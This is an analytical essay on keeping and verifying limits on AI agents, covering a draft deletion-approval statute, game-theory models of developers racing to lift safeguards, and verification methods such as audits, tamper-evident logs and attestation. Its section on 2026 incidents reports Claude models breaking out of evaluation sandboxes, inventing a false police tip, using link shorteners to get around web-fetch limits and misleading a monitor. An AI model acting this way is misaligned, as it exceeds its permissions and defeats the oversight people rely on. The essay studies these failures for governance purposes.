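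The short-list rule for human confirmation covers permanent deletion of shared data, which is narrow and fairly easy to define. A statute or a contract could turn that part of the rule into this wording:

1. No operator may let an agent make shared data unrecoverable unless a person with authority over the data has approved that specific loss. The operator is whoever runs the harness, including a developer that uses its own agents.
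2. The request must show what will be lost and who owns it. The person must answer through a device or account that the agent can't control. The approval covers only what the request showed and expires after 24 hours. Silence counts as refusal.
3. Approval is unnecessary if someone other than the agent can restore the data for at least 30 days and the agent can't shorten that period.
4. No developer may supply a setting that turns this rule off.
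5. An operator that breaks the rule must compensate the data's owner and pay a fine that rises with its revenue.
6. The regulator may allow automated review to replace approval for a named kind of data if independent tests show that it misses fewer unwanted deletions than people do. The permission ends if the error rate exceeds a published limit for two quarters in a row, or if the operator changes the reviewing model without a new test.
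7. Only the regulator may relax the rule, after 90 days' public notice. It must review the rule every two years.

The word "unrecoverable" describes a result, so the clause also covers ways of destroying a file that a ban on deletion would allow. These include overwriting the file with blanks, encrypting it and discarding the key, and changing a storage setting so that another program deletes it overnight.

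An operator might automate the approval with a script that clicks "yes". Requiring a separate device or account makes this harder for an agent that writes such a script, but it won't stop a user who deliberately sets one up. The clause should therefore say that an automatic answer isn't an approval. A developer might also sell only the model and leave customers to build the harness. The customer would then be the operator and bear the liability, which is reasonable for a company but hard to enforce against a hobbyist who edits free software at home.

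Bulk approval is harder to prevent, because a tired user could accept a list of 10,000 files without reading it. The third paragraph is a better safeguard, since most operators would probably keep recoverable copies to avoid the prompts. Avoiding the prompts this way isn't a loophole, because the owner of a deleted file could still get it back.

Suppose an agent discovers at 3 a.m. that customers' medical records are on a public web page, and nobody answers its request to delete them. The clause already allows a quick response without an emergency exception, because the agent can take the page offline or move the records to a closed folder without destroying anything. Attackers could also exploit such an exception by faking an emergency in a planted instruction. The same clause for moving money would need more thought, because delaying a payment can itself cause serious harm.

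The sixth and seventh paragraphs are meant to keep the rule from becoming obsolete. Anthropic abandoned fixed lists of safeguards for future models partly because it found them too rigid, and a rule that always required a human reviewer could have the same fault. These paragraphs let the regulator allow a better reviewer to take over, as payment providers can skip authentication while their fraud rates stay low. Regulators may move slowly, so people might answer some unnecessary prompts in the meantime, but the burden would be small because the rule covers so few actions.

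The error rate in the sixth paragraph needs a source of data, since owners don't get regular statements of deleted files. Some of the data could come from requests for the 30-day copies. Each time an owner asks for something back, the operator would record an unwanted deletion. This count would miss losses that nobody noticed within 30 days, so the regulator should also have auditors ask owners about a random sample of deletions.

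## Whether competitors would abandon the limits

How much a developer gains by breaking a promise depends largely on what its rivals do. A developer may lose few customers over a confirmation prompt while every competing agent has one, but many more once a competitor removes its own.

### The keep-or-lift game

Suppose companies A and B sell similar coding agents, and each earns $100 million a year while both keep a certain limit. A company that lifts the limit alone takes $30 million of business from the other. Lifting it also causes accidents that cost the company $10 million a year in refunds, lawsuits and lost customers. Both companies have promised to keep the limit and face a $50 million penalty for a breach. A breach has a 10% chance of being detected, so the expected penalty is $5 million. The table gives each company's earnings in millions of dollars.

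| | B keeps the limit | B lifts it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A keeps the limit | A 100, B 100 | A 70, B 115 |
| A lifts it | A 115, B 70 | A 85, B 85 |

A earns $15 million more by lifting the limit, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both lift the limit and each earns $85 million instead of the $100 million each would earn if both kept it.

A company will keep the limit if

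h + d × F ≥ G

where h is the private harm it avoids by keeping the limit, d is the chance of detection, F is the penalty and G is the gain from lifting the limit alone. In the example, the left side is 10 + 0.1 × 50 = $15 million, half of the $30 million gain. Raising the chance of detection to 40% would close the gap, and so would raising the penalty to $200 million. At 50% detection, a company that lifted the limit alone would earn only $95 million, so both would keep it.

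Liability could have the same effect by adding outsiders' losses to h, which covers only the company's own. If the accidents also cost outsiders $15 million a year and the law made the company pay, h would rise to $25 million, and the condition would hold with no change in detection or penalty.

The example assumes that G is the same whether or not the rival has lifted the limit, and that executives know all the figures. In practice, G is probably smaller than the growth in code output suggests, since much of the extra code never becomes finished software. The size of h is more controversial. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out how the view held by supporters of racing to build artificial general intelligence makes the race a prisoner's dilemma. It then argues that they have the payoffs wrong, because racing increases several risks, the prize may be smaller than it looks, and racing makes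 opponents more likely to race. The last point applies to the example, where A's extra $15 million lasts only until B responds, after which A earns $15 million less than at the start.

### When rivals cooperate

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, analysed when AI companies would keep up their investment in safety if they expected others to do the same. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. In their model, a company estimates the probability p that its rival will cooperate. Applied to a limit, their rule is that a company should keep it if

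p × (both keep) + (1 − p) × (keep alone) > p × (lift alone) + (1 − p) × (both lift)

where each bracket stands for the company's own earnings in that case. With the earnings in the table, no value of p is high enough. But companies that deal with each other year after year can reward cooperation and retaliate against a breach, which changes the payoffs. Suppose that both keeping the limit still brings each company $100 million, lifting alone brings $90 million, both lifting brings $80 million and keeping alone brings $60 million. A company should then keep the limit if it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is more than two in three. If keeping alone brought $75 million, a chance of more than one in three would be enough.

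Askell and colleagues identify five factors that make cooperation more likely:

- High trust: each company is more confident that the other will cooperate.
- Shared upside: both gain more when both cooperate.
- Low exposure: a company loses less if it cooperates and the other doesn't.
- Low advantage: a company gains less by exploiting the other's cooperation.
- Shared downside: both lose more when neither cooperates.

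The change from $60 million to $75 million is an example of lower exposure. Regulation, liability and customers who pay more for safe products can affect these factors, and the paper suggests these pressures explain why drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety. Self-regulation has a mixed record. Experts generally consider the American nuclear industry's inspection body more successful than the chemical industry's equivalent programme, possibly because a government regulator can monitor the nuclear programme and impose sanctions.

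Askell and colleagues assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, and they mostly treat companies as if they cared only about profit. They also assume that companies either cooperate or defect, do so deliberately, and understand each other's actions perfectly. They acknowledge that these are simplifications. The last two assumptions matter a great deal for sandboxes, because a company can leave an environment open by mistake, and a rival may be unable to tell a mistake from a deliberate breach. Askell and colleagues therefore see some value in forgiveness, which can keep one error from starting a cycle of distrust.

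### More rivals, and more knowledge of them

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI, so it can show what happens when more companies join the race, which a two-company game can't. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. When μ is high, differences in capability affect who wins more than differences in safety do. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing to a rival. At e = 0 it doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

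If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. Doubling the number of teams then halves the precautions, unless the teams were already choosing the maximum. If every team knows every team's capability, the leading team chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team, again up to 1. With e = 1, a team ahead by 0.3 chooses s = 0.3, because more caution would let its rival win. The formulas give the following chances of disaster for μ = 2 and e = 1.

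| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra rivals usually increase the danger, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when more teams compete. Reducing enmity always helps. With five fully informed teams, halving enmity lowers the chance of disaster from 67% to 45%.

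Armstrong and colleagues assume that there is a single finish line, that only the winner can cause a disaster, and that all teams are equally hostile to one another. None of these assumptions fits agent products well, since several companies sell them at once and any of those companies can cause harm. Their model better describes limits on research, such as a training sandbox that delays the next AI system.

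The finding about information is compatible with the view of Askell and colleagues that openness builds trust, because the two papers are about different information. A company that learns a rival is nearly as capable has a reason to cut corners. Learning that the rival still keeps its sandbox closed gives the company a reason to keep its own closed too. AI companies routinely publish benchmark scores and disclose much less about their sandboxes, so their rivals mostly get the more dangerous kind of information.

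The length of a race also affects whether competitors would abandon the limits. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which developers who follow safety procedures lose some of their payoff each round and move more slowly than those who don't. Whether safe or unsafe behaviour spreads depends partly on how many rounds it takes to reach the goal. A company that expects a decisive breakthrough next year may therefore behave differently from one that expects decades of competition.

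*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also tested how people behave in such a race. Paired participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and had a higher immediate payoff, but each player who chose it accumulated a risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The study concludes that unsafe choices can come from early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, not just attitudes to risk. The participants didn't have boards and lawyers, as executives do, but the result suggests that a company might lift a limit because a rival seems to be pulling ahead, even if the calculation favours keeping it.

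### Who can lift a limit

Groups other than rival laboratories can also undo a limit. In its October proposals on cybersecurity, OpenAI asks governments to place duties on model developers, services that host models, organisations that offer AI applications, and users.

Many companies build a harness around another company's model. They control the prompts, the gate, the memory and often the sandbox, while the model's developer controls only the model and its terms of use. If the developer extended its commitment to these customers, for example by requiring them to ask before an agent deletes shared data, it would risk losing more business, because they might switch to a supplier that doesn't require this.

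Users lift limits to save time. On their own machines, the chance of detection is close to zero and there is usually no penalty, so the condition reduces to h ≥ G, meaning that the risk to the user must be at least as great as the convenience to the user.

Many people choose to run agents without some of these limits. One example is OpenClaw, an open-source agent, earlier called Clawdbot and then Moltbot, that runs on the user's own computer. It can book flights, sort email and do other chores, but according to TechSpot this requires full access to the user's device, files and login credentials. It also remembers everything across conversations, according to the security blog HackingPassion. A user who sets it up this way gives up least privilege, bounded memory and most of the benefit of a sandbox.

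Its use grew rapidly in late January 2026. The security company Censys counted an increase from around 1,000 to more than 21,000 copies reachable from the public internet in under a week, SecurityBrief Asia reports. Another security company, SecurityScorecard, found 40,214, according to TechRadar's *'The math is simple'*. About 63% of the deployments SecurityScorecard observed appeared vulnerable to attackers running their own code on them.

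The exposure came mainly from users changing the defaults. According to findings by the security company Bitsight, described in Enterprise Security Tech, OpenClaw enforces authentication and accepts connections only from the same computer unless the user deliberately changes this. Many users weakened these protections for convenience, for example by running the agent on a cloud server and opening it to every network. A scan of the internet finds only the exposed copies, so these counts don't show what share of all users did so. But they do show that tens of thousands of people can remove a safe default within weeks, with no company pushing them to compete.

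OpenClaw is a harness, so its users still need a model. If a company hosts that model, it can refuse to serve them. Nobody can refuse service to users who run an open-weight model, which anyone can download. They can pair it with any harness, or edit the harness to remove its limits. A law could still punish them for any harm they cause, but no developer's promise would apply.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Chinese open-weight models are catching up with those of the American laboratories and putting advanced capabilities beyond the control of any single company or government. A commitment by the leading developers would therefore restrain a given level of capability only until a downloadable model reached it. If that took a year, governments and companies would have a year to fix the security flaws that an unrestrained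 agent of that strength could exploit. The commitment would still cover the developers' newest models, which can do the most damage.

### Evidence that competition loosens limits

OpenAI wrote the possibility of following a rival into its own safety policy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the safeguards it requires for models with dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. If another developer releases a model with such capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done, and then meet three conditions:

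1. It assesses that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
2. It publicly acknowledges the change.
3. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

The clause could affect the limits on agents. The framework's list of ways to show that a misaligned model can't cause severe harm includes restricted permissions and a system design that denies the model the means to act.

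If two companies both followed the third condition, they couldn't lower each other's safeguards step by step, because neither could use the clause to adopt weaker safeguards than the other. But either could drop to just above a third company that had no such rule, which would let the least careful developer set the standard. The first condition also becomes easier to meet as the rival becomes more reckless, because the rival has already raised the overall risk. The clause doesn't require OpenAI to restore its safeguards if the rival later improves.

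The analysis by Askell and colleagues suggests a case for OpenAI's clause. A company that can respond to a breach has less exposure, so it may be willing to promise more. Rivals that expect a response also gain less by moving first. The clause is evidence that OpenAI expected competitive pressure, but it doesn't show that OpenAI has ever lowered a safeguard because of that pressure.

The framework is also changing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) links the rewrite to the Astra model approaching the framework's "critical" threshold for cyber capability. Under the 2025 text, OpenAI had to halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. That text also said that OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, and OpenAI applied its strictest security requirements to work on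 Astra in the meantime. Both points weaken the suspicion that OpenAI is changing the rule because it is becoming burdensome.

Anthropic gave competition as the main reason for dropping its pause commitment in February 2026. Memory features are a closer example for the five limits. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each expanded memory after a competitor had done so. Anthropic and OpenAI also introduced automated review within about a month of each other. Competition is a plausible cause in both cases, but companies would probably have made some of these changes anyway, since users liked memory and were ignoring confirmation prompts.

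A lot of money also depends on continued AI progress. Axios reports that the AI narrative now influences roughly 40% of the stock market, and that American companies and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead.

### Evidence that companies can hold back

OpenAI and Anthropic each tightened their containment and paused some training in the summer of 2026 without waiting for the other to agree, although this delayed their research. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* notes, however, that neither company is stopping.

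The game helps explain why they acted. The break-ins showed both companies that a weak sandbox could lead to investigations, serious damage to their reputations and possible lawsuits, so their estimates of h probably rose. Since both had incidents at about the same time, each could also expect the other to slow down. This is good evidence that a company will keep a limit after a damaging failure, but weaker evidence that it will keep one when nothing has gone wrong for two years. During the same summer, Anthropic made automated review the default in Claude Code. Competition therefore loosened one limit at Anthropic while safety concerns tightened another.

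Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that the company would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Askell and colleagues describe this kind of reciprocation, and it happened without a law. Competition law is an obstacle to wider agreements because it restricts deals between rivals. If five companies agreed to keep a confirmation prompt, a regulator might see them as agreeing not to compete on convenience. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants an American antitrust waiver so that companies can coordinate, but Constantin points out that in Europe they have nobody to ask for one.

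Employees have asked for coordination too. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from July, has 1,171 signatories from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories ask the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The statement doesn't mention sandboxes, prompts or any other limit on agents.

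It also says that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatures are therefore better evidence that people at these companies would prefer everyone to hold back than that any one company would hold back alone. They may still raise trust. Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination, and that he would like laboratories to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily.

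OpenAI's leaders have since made the same argument publicly. Altman and Brockman's 30 November post, *People must remain in control of the future*, proposes shared safety standards. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the post argues that a laboratory that holds back alone can lose ground, and describes OpenAI's own pause as a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI also decided to publish a measure of how its models improve over time. Armstrong and colleagues' reasoning implies that publishing it could increase the pressure on rivals unless the companies first agree on what each must do at a given level. The post doesn't specify the first threshold or the evidence needed to pass it. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicts that getting every leading developer to agree will be hard.

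### Pressure from customers and insurers

Business customers could give developers a reason to keep limits even without an agreement between rivals. A bank that refuses to buy an agent without a sandbox reduces G, because a developer that lifts the limit loses the bank's business. Anthropic's stricter settings for administrators and health-privacy customers suggest that some such demand already exists. But business customers have also adopted automated review, so their preferences don't all favour stricter limits.

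Customers can reward a developer only for the safety measures they can see. Askell and colleagues doubt that buyers can judge the safety of a complex AI system. A customer who asks about confirmation prompts, for example, may never ask how the developer isolates its training runs.

An insurer could charge a company more for lifting the limit. In the original example, an extra $15 million a year would close the gap exactly, and the company would pay it whether or not an accident happened. The insurer would also have a reason to inspect the company before setting the price, because it would have to pay for accidents. For now, this is more a possibility than an observed effect. Insurers have little history from which to price the risk of a rogue agent, and Askell and colleagues warn that some harms could be too large for a company or its insurer to cover. If a policy pays out at most $100 million,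 the insurer has no reason to distinguish between a $100 million accident and a $10 billion one.

### How strong the temptation is for each limit

The table gives a rough judgement for each limit, based on how much a developer or user would gain if they alone lifted it and how much of the harm they would suffer themselves.

| Limit | Gain from lifting it alone | Harm to whoever lifts it | Temptation |
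| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human confirmation of every action | Large and immediate | Small, if automated review replaces it | Very strong |
| Human confirmation of a short list of actions | Small | Moderate | Weak |
| Bounded memory | Large, since users value continuity | Small or hard to trace | Strong |
| Permission gating | Small for developers, larger for users | Moderate | Weak for developers, moderate for users |
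| Least privilege | Small for developers, larger for users | Potentially large for users, who tend to ignore it | Weak for developers, strong for users |
| Sandbox in products | Small, since it removes the need for many prompts | Moderate | Weak |
| Sandbox in training and testing | Faster research | Large after a break-in | Moderate, but rises in a close race |

The most closely documented product no longer asks users to confirm every action by default, so committing to that rule would mean reversing a change that users welcomed. Requiring confirmation only for a short list of irreversible actions would be much easier to defend. A competitor that dropped this requirement would spare its customers perhaps 80 prompts in a job of 10,000 actions, but it would have to explain why its agent can delete a team's data without asking.

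Limits on memory are harder to keep because memory's benefits are obvious and its harms come later. If an agent misbehaves in June because of a note it wrote in March, the user may blame the model or the June request. Developers might still accept a rule that an agent's notes can't grant it permissions, since the rule would take away little of what users like about memory.

The temptation to abandon least privilege comes mainly from users and their employers. Giving an agent an administrator's credentials takes a minute, while working out which narrow rights it needs takes much longer. Developers can reduce the gain from lifting the limit, without penalizing anyone, by making limited credentials easier to grant than an administrator's.

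The incentives are most dangerous for the sandbox around training and testing. Customers don't see it, so they can't reward a developer for keeping it, and weakening it can save weeks when a rival is close behind. The 2026 incidents have made developers cautious for now. But a gap is unlikely to be detected when only people who work for the company know about it, and in the two-company example a low chance of detection was enough to make both companies lift the limit.

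## How compliance could be verified

In the two-company example, both companies lifted the limit partly because a breach had only a 10% chance of detection. To raise that chance, someone outside the company has to be able to answer three questions:

1. Does the limit exist?
2. Is it switched on everywhere it should be?
3. Does anything run outside it?

An inspector can show that a sandbox works with one demonstration, by starting an agent in it, telling the agent to open a forbidden address and watching the request fail. To verify that the company sandboxes all its agents, the inspector needs a list of every environment in which it runs them, and has to check each one or a random sample. The inspector also has to know that the list is complete. Checking the listed environments can't establish that, because an agent on an unlisted server may leave no trace in them.

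Companies can get the second and third questions wrong about themselves. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failure on the second question. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant only for internal use switched off Anthropic's bioweapon filters for all traffic through the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access. The same setting switched off the logging, so finding the dangerous exchanges later required going back to the raw transcripts. These filters are not one of the five limits, but a permission gate could be switched off in the same way. On the third question, thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists "an instance of unmonitored unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources" among the contents of the company's August 2026 report.

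The third question is hardest to answer for internal deployment, meaning a developer's use of its own models inside the company, including models it never releases. Thousands of customers can test a product, and some will notice if a confirmation prompt disappears, but only employees can reach an internal agent. Researchers set up new environments all the time and often have the access rights to start a run that isn't on any list. Internal models may also be more capable than any available to customers. One of the two internal models in Anthropic's August report is roughly as capable as Mythos 5, and Anthropic doesn't expect to deploy it widely even inside the company.

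### What developers publish

The easiest method is for the developer to publish a description of the limit. This exposes few secrets, although a very detailed account of a sandbox could help an attacker. The description proves only that the developer made a statement, but that is still useful where a law such as California's penalizes companies for breaking their published frameworks.

Most developers of agents don't publish even that much. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025, with 45 fields of information for each. Eight of those fields concern safety, and the researchers found no public information for 135 of the resulting 240 entries (56%).

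| What the developer had documented | Agents, out of 30 |
| --- | --- |
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| A sandbox or virtual machine | 9 |
| A safety evaluation of the agent itself, beyond its underlying model | 4 |
| Testing by a third party | 3 |

Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex were the three agents with documented outside testing. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields. Platforms on which businesses build their own agents had the largest gaps, with 66% of their safety entries empty, compared with 44% for chat products.

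These figures are based on documents, so they don't show that the other 21 agents had no sandbox. Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents, but they gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries. Only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. Some products will have changed since. The Index also excludes agents that companies use only internally, so it contains no evidence on the hardest case to verify.

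ChatGPT Agent attaches a digital signature to each web request it sends, and a website can check the signature against a public key to confirm where the request came from. None of the other 29 agents did this, and six presented themselves to websites as ordinary browsers. If every developer adopted this method, outsiders could trace an unwanted action to its source without the developer's help. However, a developer that wanted to hide a run could leave the signature off, so the method would mainly help outsiders detect carelessness.

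### What self-inspection missed in 2026

A company can also search its own records and publish what it finds. Anthropic did this more openly than most companies in 2026, and its disclosures show that a company can miss a lot even when it searches willingly.

| Event | When it happened | When Anthropic found it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Break-in by an early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August |
| Break-ins by three other Claude models | April or later | 24 July |
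| False tip to the Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September |

Anthropic found the three later break-ins within a day of starting to look, which suggests that it could have found them earlier. None of the three affected organisations had raised the alarm, and the two that Anthropic could initially reach had not noticed the break-ins.

Anthropic's first review missed the January break-in because the transcripts were not among the roughly 141,000 it examined. Anthropic had used an AI agent to search for evaluations in which Claude could have reached the internet, and the search missed a set of them. Staff found the missing set in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI models. An outside request for the records therefore led Anthropic to find what its own review had missed.

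Anthropic's wider search of 481 million transcripts first looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts. The search found the four known incidents again. This is a useful check on its accuracy, but it is limited because the company already knew what those incidents looked like. The search covered many evaluations and training environments, but Anthropic doesn't describe it as covering everything its models do.

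The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out a problem with reporting requirements. The EU requires companies to report serious incidents, and OpenAI has asked Congress to require prompt written notice when a model circumvents security controls. These duties apply only once a company knows what happened, and finding out is expensive. A company that searches less will have less to report, so a reporting duty needs to come with a duty to search.

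The false police tip came to light later still. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists it among several kinds of unintended action that the company considers much less severe than the break-ins. An older model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder, it filled in the tip form and claimed to have seen someone matching the description, although the site contained no description. According to a police statement quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the department received the tip on 18 July, Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September, and the police heard about it nine days after that, on 7 October. The department called the delay unacceptable, although its system had marked the tip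 as spam and no investigator received it.

An inspector checking compliance might have passed this run, because Anthropic had banned purchases, logins, new accounts, the use of personal data and destructive submissions, but had not banned sending forms. In other cases, Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool that fetches web pages, even though those limits were switched on. Inspectors therefore have to try to defeat the limits as well as check the settings.

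Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic will keep live internet access off for internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. The company will decide for itself when it has met that condition.

### Outside audits

An auditor examines a company's systems and records at intervals and reports on whether they match its promises. Audits can answer the first question well, but how well they answer the second depends on how common breaches are. A small sample will reveal a common breach. For example, if 5% of environments lack a sandbox, a random check of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

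Rare breaches are much harder to find. If k of N transcripts show a breach, a random sample of n includes at least one of them with a probability of about

1 − (1 − n/N)ᵏ

Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs, six of which involved a break-in. An auditor who read 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts would have had a 4% chance of seeing one of the six, and would have had to read about 55,000 for a 95% chance. Auditors therefore need to choose their samples by risk, starting with cybersecurity tests and runs that produced unusual network traffic.

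Repeated inspections also help. In the two-company game, a 40% chance of detection was enough to make the limit worth keeping. Four independent inspections a year reach that figure if each has a 12% chance of catching the breach. If the company knows the dates in advance, the inspections aren't independent, because it can tidy up before each one.

METR's work for Anthropic shows what access an auditor can get. For a report on the risk of sabotage by its models, Anthropic gave METR and an internal team evidence that the published version leaves out. Both reviews agreed with the company's overall assessment of the risk but questioned some of its arguments and evidence. METR has a wider agreement for the 2026 break-ins, which lets it see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with it. The first term is eight weeks, and Anthropic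 says it intends to allow as much time as METR needs.

Inspections are weaker when the company supplies the list of what there is to inspect, as it usually does. If the January transcripts had stayed off that list, METR might never have asked for them. Permission to talk to employees partly makes up for this, since an engineer may mention a cluster of machines that appears in no document. The company also usually chooses the auditor, as the six companies in the White House Accord will, and an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

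An auditor who reads transcripts may see confidential information, including customers' data, unreleased models and the details of security flaws. Confidentiality agreements reduce the risk of a leak, but they can stop the auditor from publishing the evidence behind a conclusion. Readers then have to trust the auditor instead of the company.

### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works at the company continuously but reports to someone else, such as a regulator. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators in this position. An evaluator with a desk, a staff account and permission to read the system that assigns jobs to computers could see new environments as researchers create them. If a group of machines was busy and no registered project explained it, the evaluator could ask the researchers about it in person.

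This makes embedded evaluators the first method in this order that can make real progress on the third question. They don't depend on a list prepared for them, and the company can't tidy up before they visit because they are always there. They can also check a limit at the time it matters. In the Claude incidents, someone who tested the network connection before the evaluation began would have found it open.

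At one transcript a minute for eight hours a day, one evaluator would need about 83 working years to read the 9.2 million transcripts that Anthropic's search flagged, so evaluators will have to use AI models for most of the reading. They should preferably use a model from another company, because Claude's reasoning about its simulated surroundings had already misled one of Anthropic's own monitors.

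Evaluators may also come to share the outlook of the colleagues they work with. Rotating them every year or two would help, but it would remove people who have just learned how the systems work. A manager determined to hide a run could rent computers elsewhere under another name, and an evaluator in the main office wouldn't see them.

Embedding an evaluator in a company exposes more secrets than any other verification method, including research ideas, release plans and unfinished models that a competitor would pay for. The company could reasonably ask to bar the evaluator from working for a rival for a year or two afterwards, but it would be less reasonable to insist on approving each question the evaluator asks.

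### Tamper-evident logs

Auditors and evaluators both rely on records that the company could edit. A tamper-evident log makes the editing visible. The harness writes an entry for each action and computes a fingerprint that covers both the new entry and the previous fingerprint:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the new entry, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint, and H is a function whose output changes unpredictably if any part of its input changes. If someone alters entry 500, its fingerprint changes, and so does every later one. If the developer sends the latest fingerprint to an outside body every hour, the developer cannot rewrite anything more than an hour old without producing a mismatch.

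A fingerprint doesn't reveal the log entries behind it, so the outside body that holds it learns almost nothing. The developer can therefore commit to a full record of an agent's actions today and show an auditor only the relevant part next year. Jing's four-role system kept a log that the agent couldn't edit. Fingerprints held by an outside body also protect a log from the developer, who might want to change it.

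A log can't show an action that nobody recorded. In the contractor case, the problem was missing records, and a chain of fingerprints over the remaining entries would have looked intact. A partial remedy is for the harness to run a tool call only after the log has returned a receipt, so that no single setting could turn off logging and leave the agent running.

A stronger check is to compare the gate's log with records kept by someone else. Suppose a developer commits that no agent will delete a remote branch without the gate's approval. The company that hosts the code keeps its own history of deletions and the credentials used for them. If that history shows 1,204 deletions by agents and the gate's log shows 1,200, four bypassed the gate. This answers the third question for one service and requires only matching two files. It works because the developer doesn't control the host's history.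 Cloud providers keep similar records of network traffic, and banks keep them for payments. The comparison fails if an agent uses a person's credentials, because the host then records the deletion as human, so the rule must also give each agent its own credentials.

### Attestation and Private Cloud Compute

A log shows what an agent did only if the software writing it recorded events accurately. Attestation helps verify that software by providing a cryptographic report of what the machine is running. A security chip in the machine takes a fingerprint of the code as it loads and signs it with a key that can't be copied out of the chip. Anyone who trusts the chip's maker can check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of an approved version.

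The best-developed example in consumer AI is a service Apple introduced in 2024 for requests that are too demanding for a phone. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* starts from the observation that when a cloud service promises not to log users' data, researchers generally have no way to check. Apple promises to use the data only to answer the request and to keep none of it afterwards. The system works as follows:

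1. Apple enters a fingerprint of each version of the server software in a public log. Nobody can remove an entry without detection.
2. When a server starts, its security chip lets it load only code that Apple has signed, and nothing can add code while the server is running.
3. The user's phone asks for the server's certificate and a signed report of its software.
4. If the software matches an entry in the public log, the phone encrypts the request so that only approved servers can read it. If it doesn't match, the phone sends nothing.
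5. The server answers and deletes the request. It also encrypts its storage with random keys that it replaces at every restart, so data written there becomes unreadable.

Apple left out the tools administrators normally use to log in to a server remotely, because an engineer fixing a fault could use them to see people's data. It publishes the software for researchers to examine, provides tools for running it on a Mac, and pays for reports of serious flaws.

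The phone's refusal in step 4 is the main means of enforcement, though it makes cheating discoverable rather than impossible. If Apple installed a version that secretly kept users' requests, it would have to enter that version in the log, where researchers could eventually study it, or phones would stop sending data. However, Apple may take up to 90 days to publish the software behind an entry, so such a version could run for most of that time before anyone outside Apple could inspect it.

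The security firm Trail of Bits praises Apple's design in *PCC* (2024) but points out that Apple effectively owns the keys behind the attestation, so users get only limited guarantees. Apple also makes the promise, writes the software and vouches for the hardware. It has an outside observer monitor part of its process for checking new servers, which helps. But most of the design defends against intruders and careless staff, while a binding commitment has to constrain the company that runs the servers.

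Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced in 2026 that the service would also run in another company's data centres for the first time, on Google Cloud. According to InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026), that version combines security features in NVIDIA's AI chips and Intel's processors with a Google chip that anchors the chain of trust. Forging a report may be harder when several companies supply the hardware behind it, but Apple still writes the phone software that accepts or rejects reports.

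An agent developer could copy much of this. The attestation would cover both the harness and its permission policy, because the gate's program is the same even when its policy is empty. Whichever outside service the agent needs could take the phone's role. For example, a code host could issue access tokens only to a harness that proves it is running an approved gate.

Three features of agents make the copy less complete:

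- Apple's servers can't compile or load new code while they run, but writing and running new code is most of a coding agent's job. The developer would have to run that code on a separate machine and attest to that machine's network settings as well.
- Apple avoids general logging to protect privacy, while an auditor of agents wants a full record. A harness could keep the two apart by logging what kind of action the gate approved and leaving out the content, though some breaches are visible only in the content.
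- An internal training run may need nothing from an outside service. With nobody in a position to refuse, the developer can simply run the agent on a machine that produces no report.

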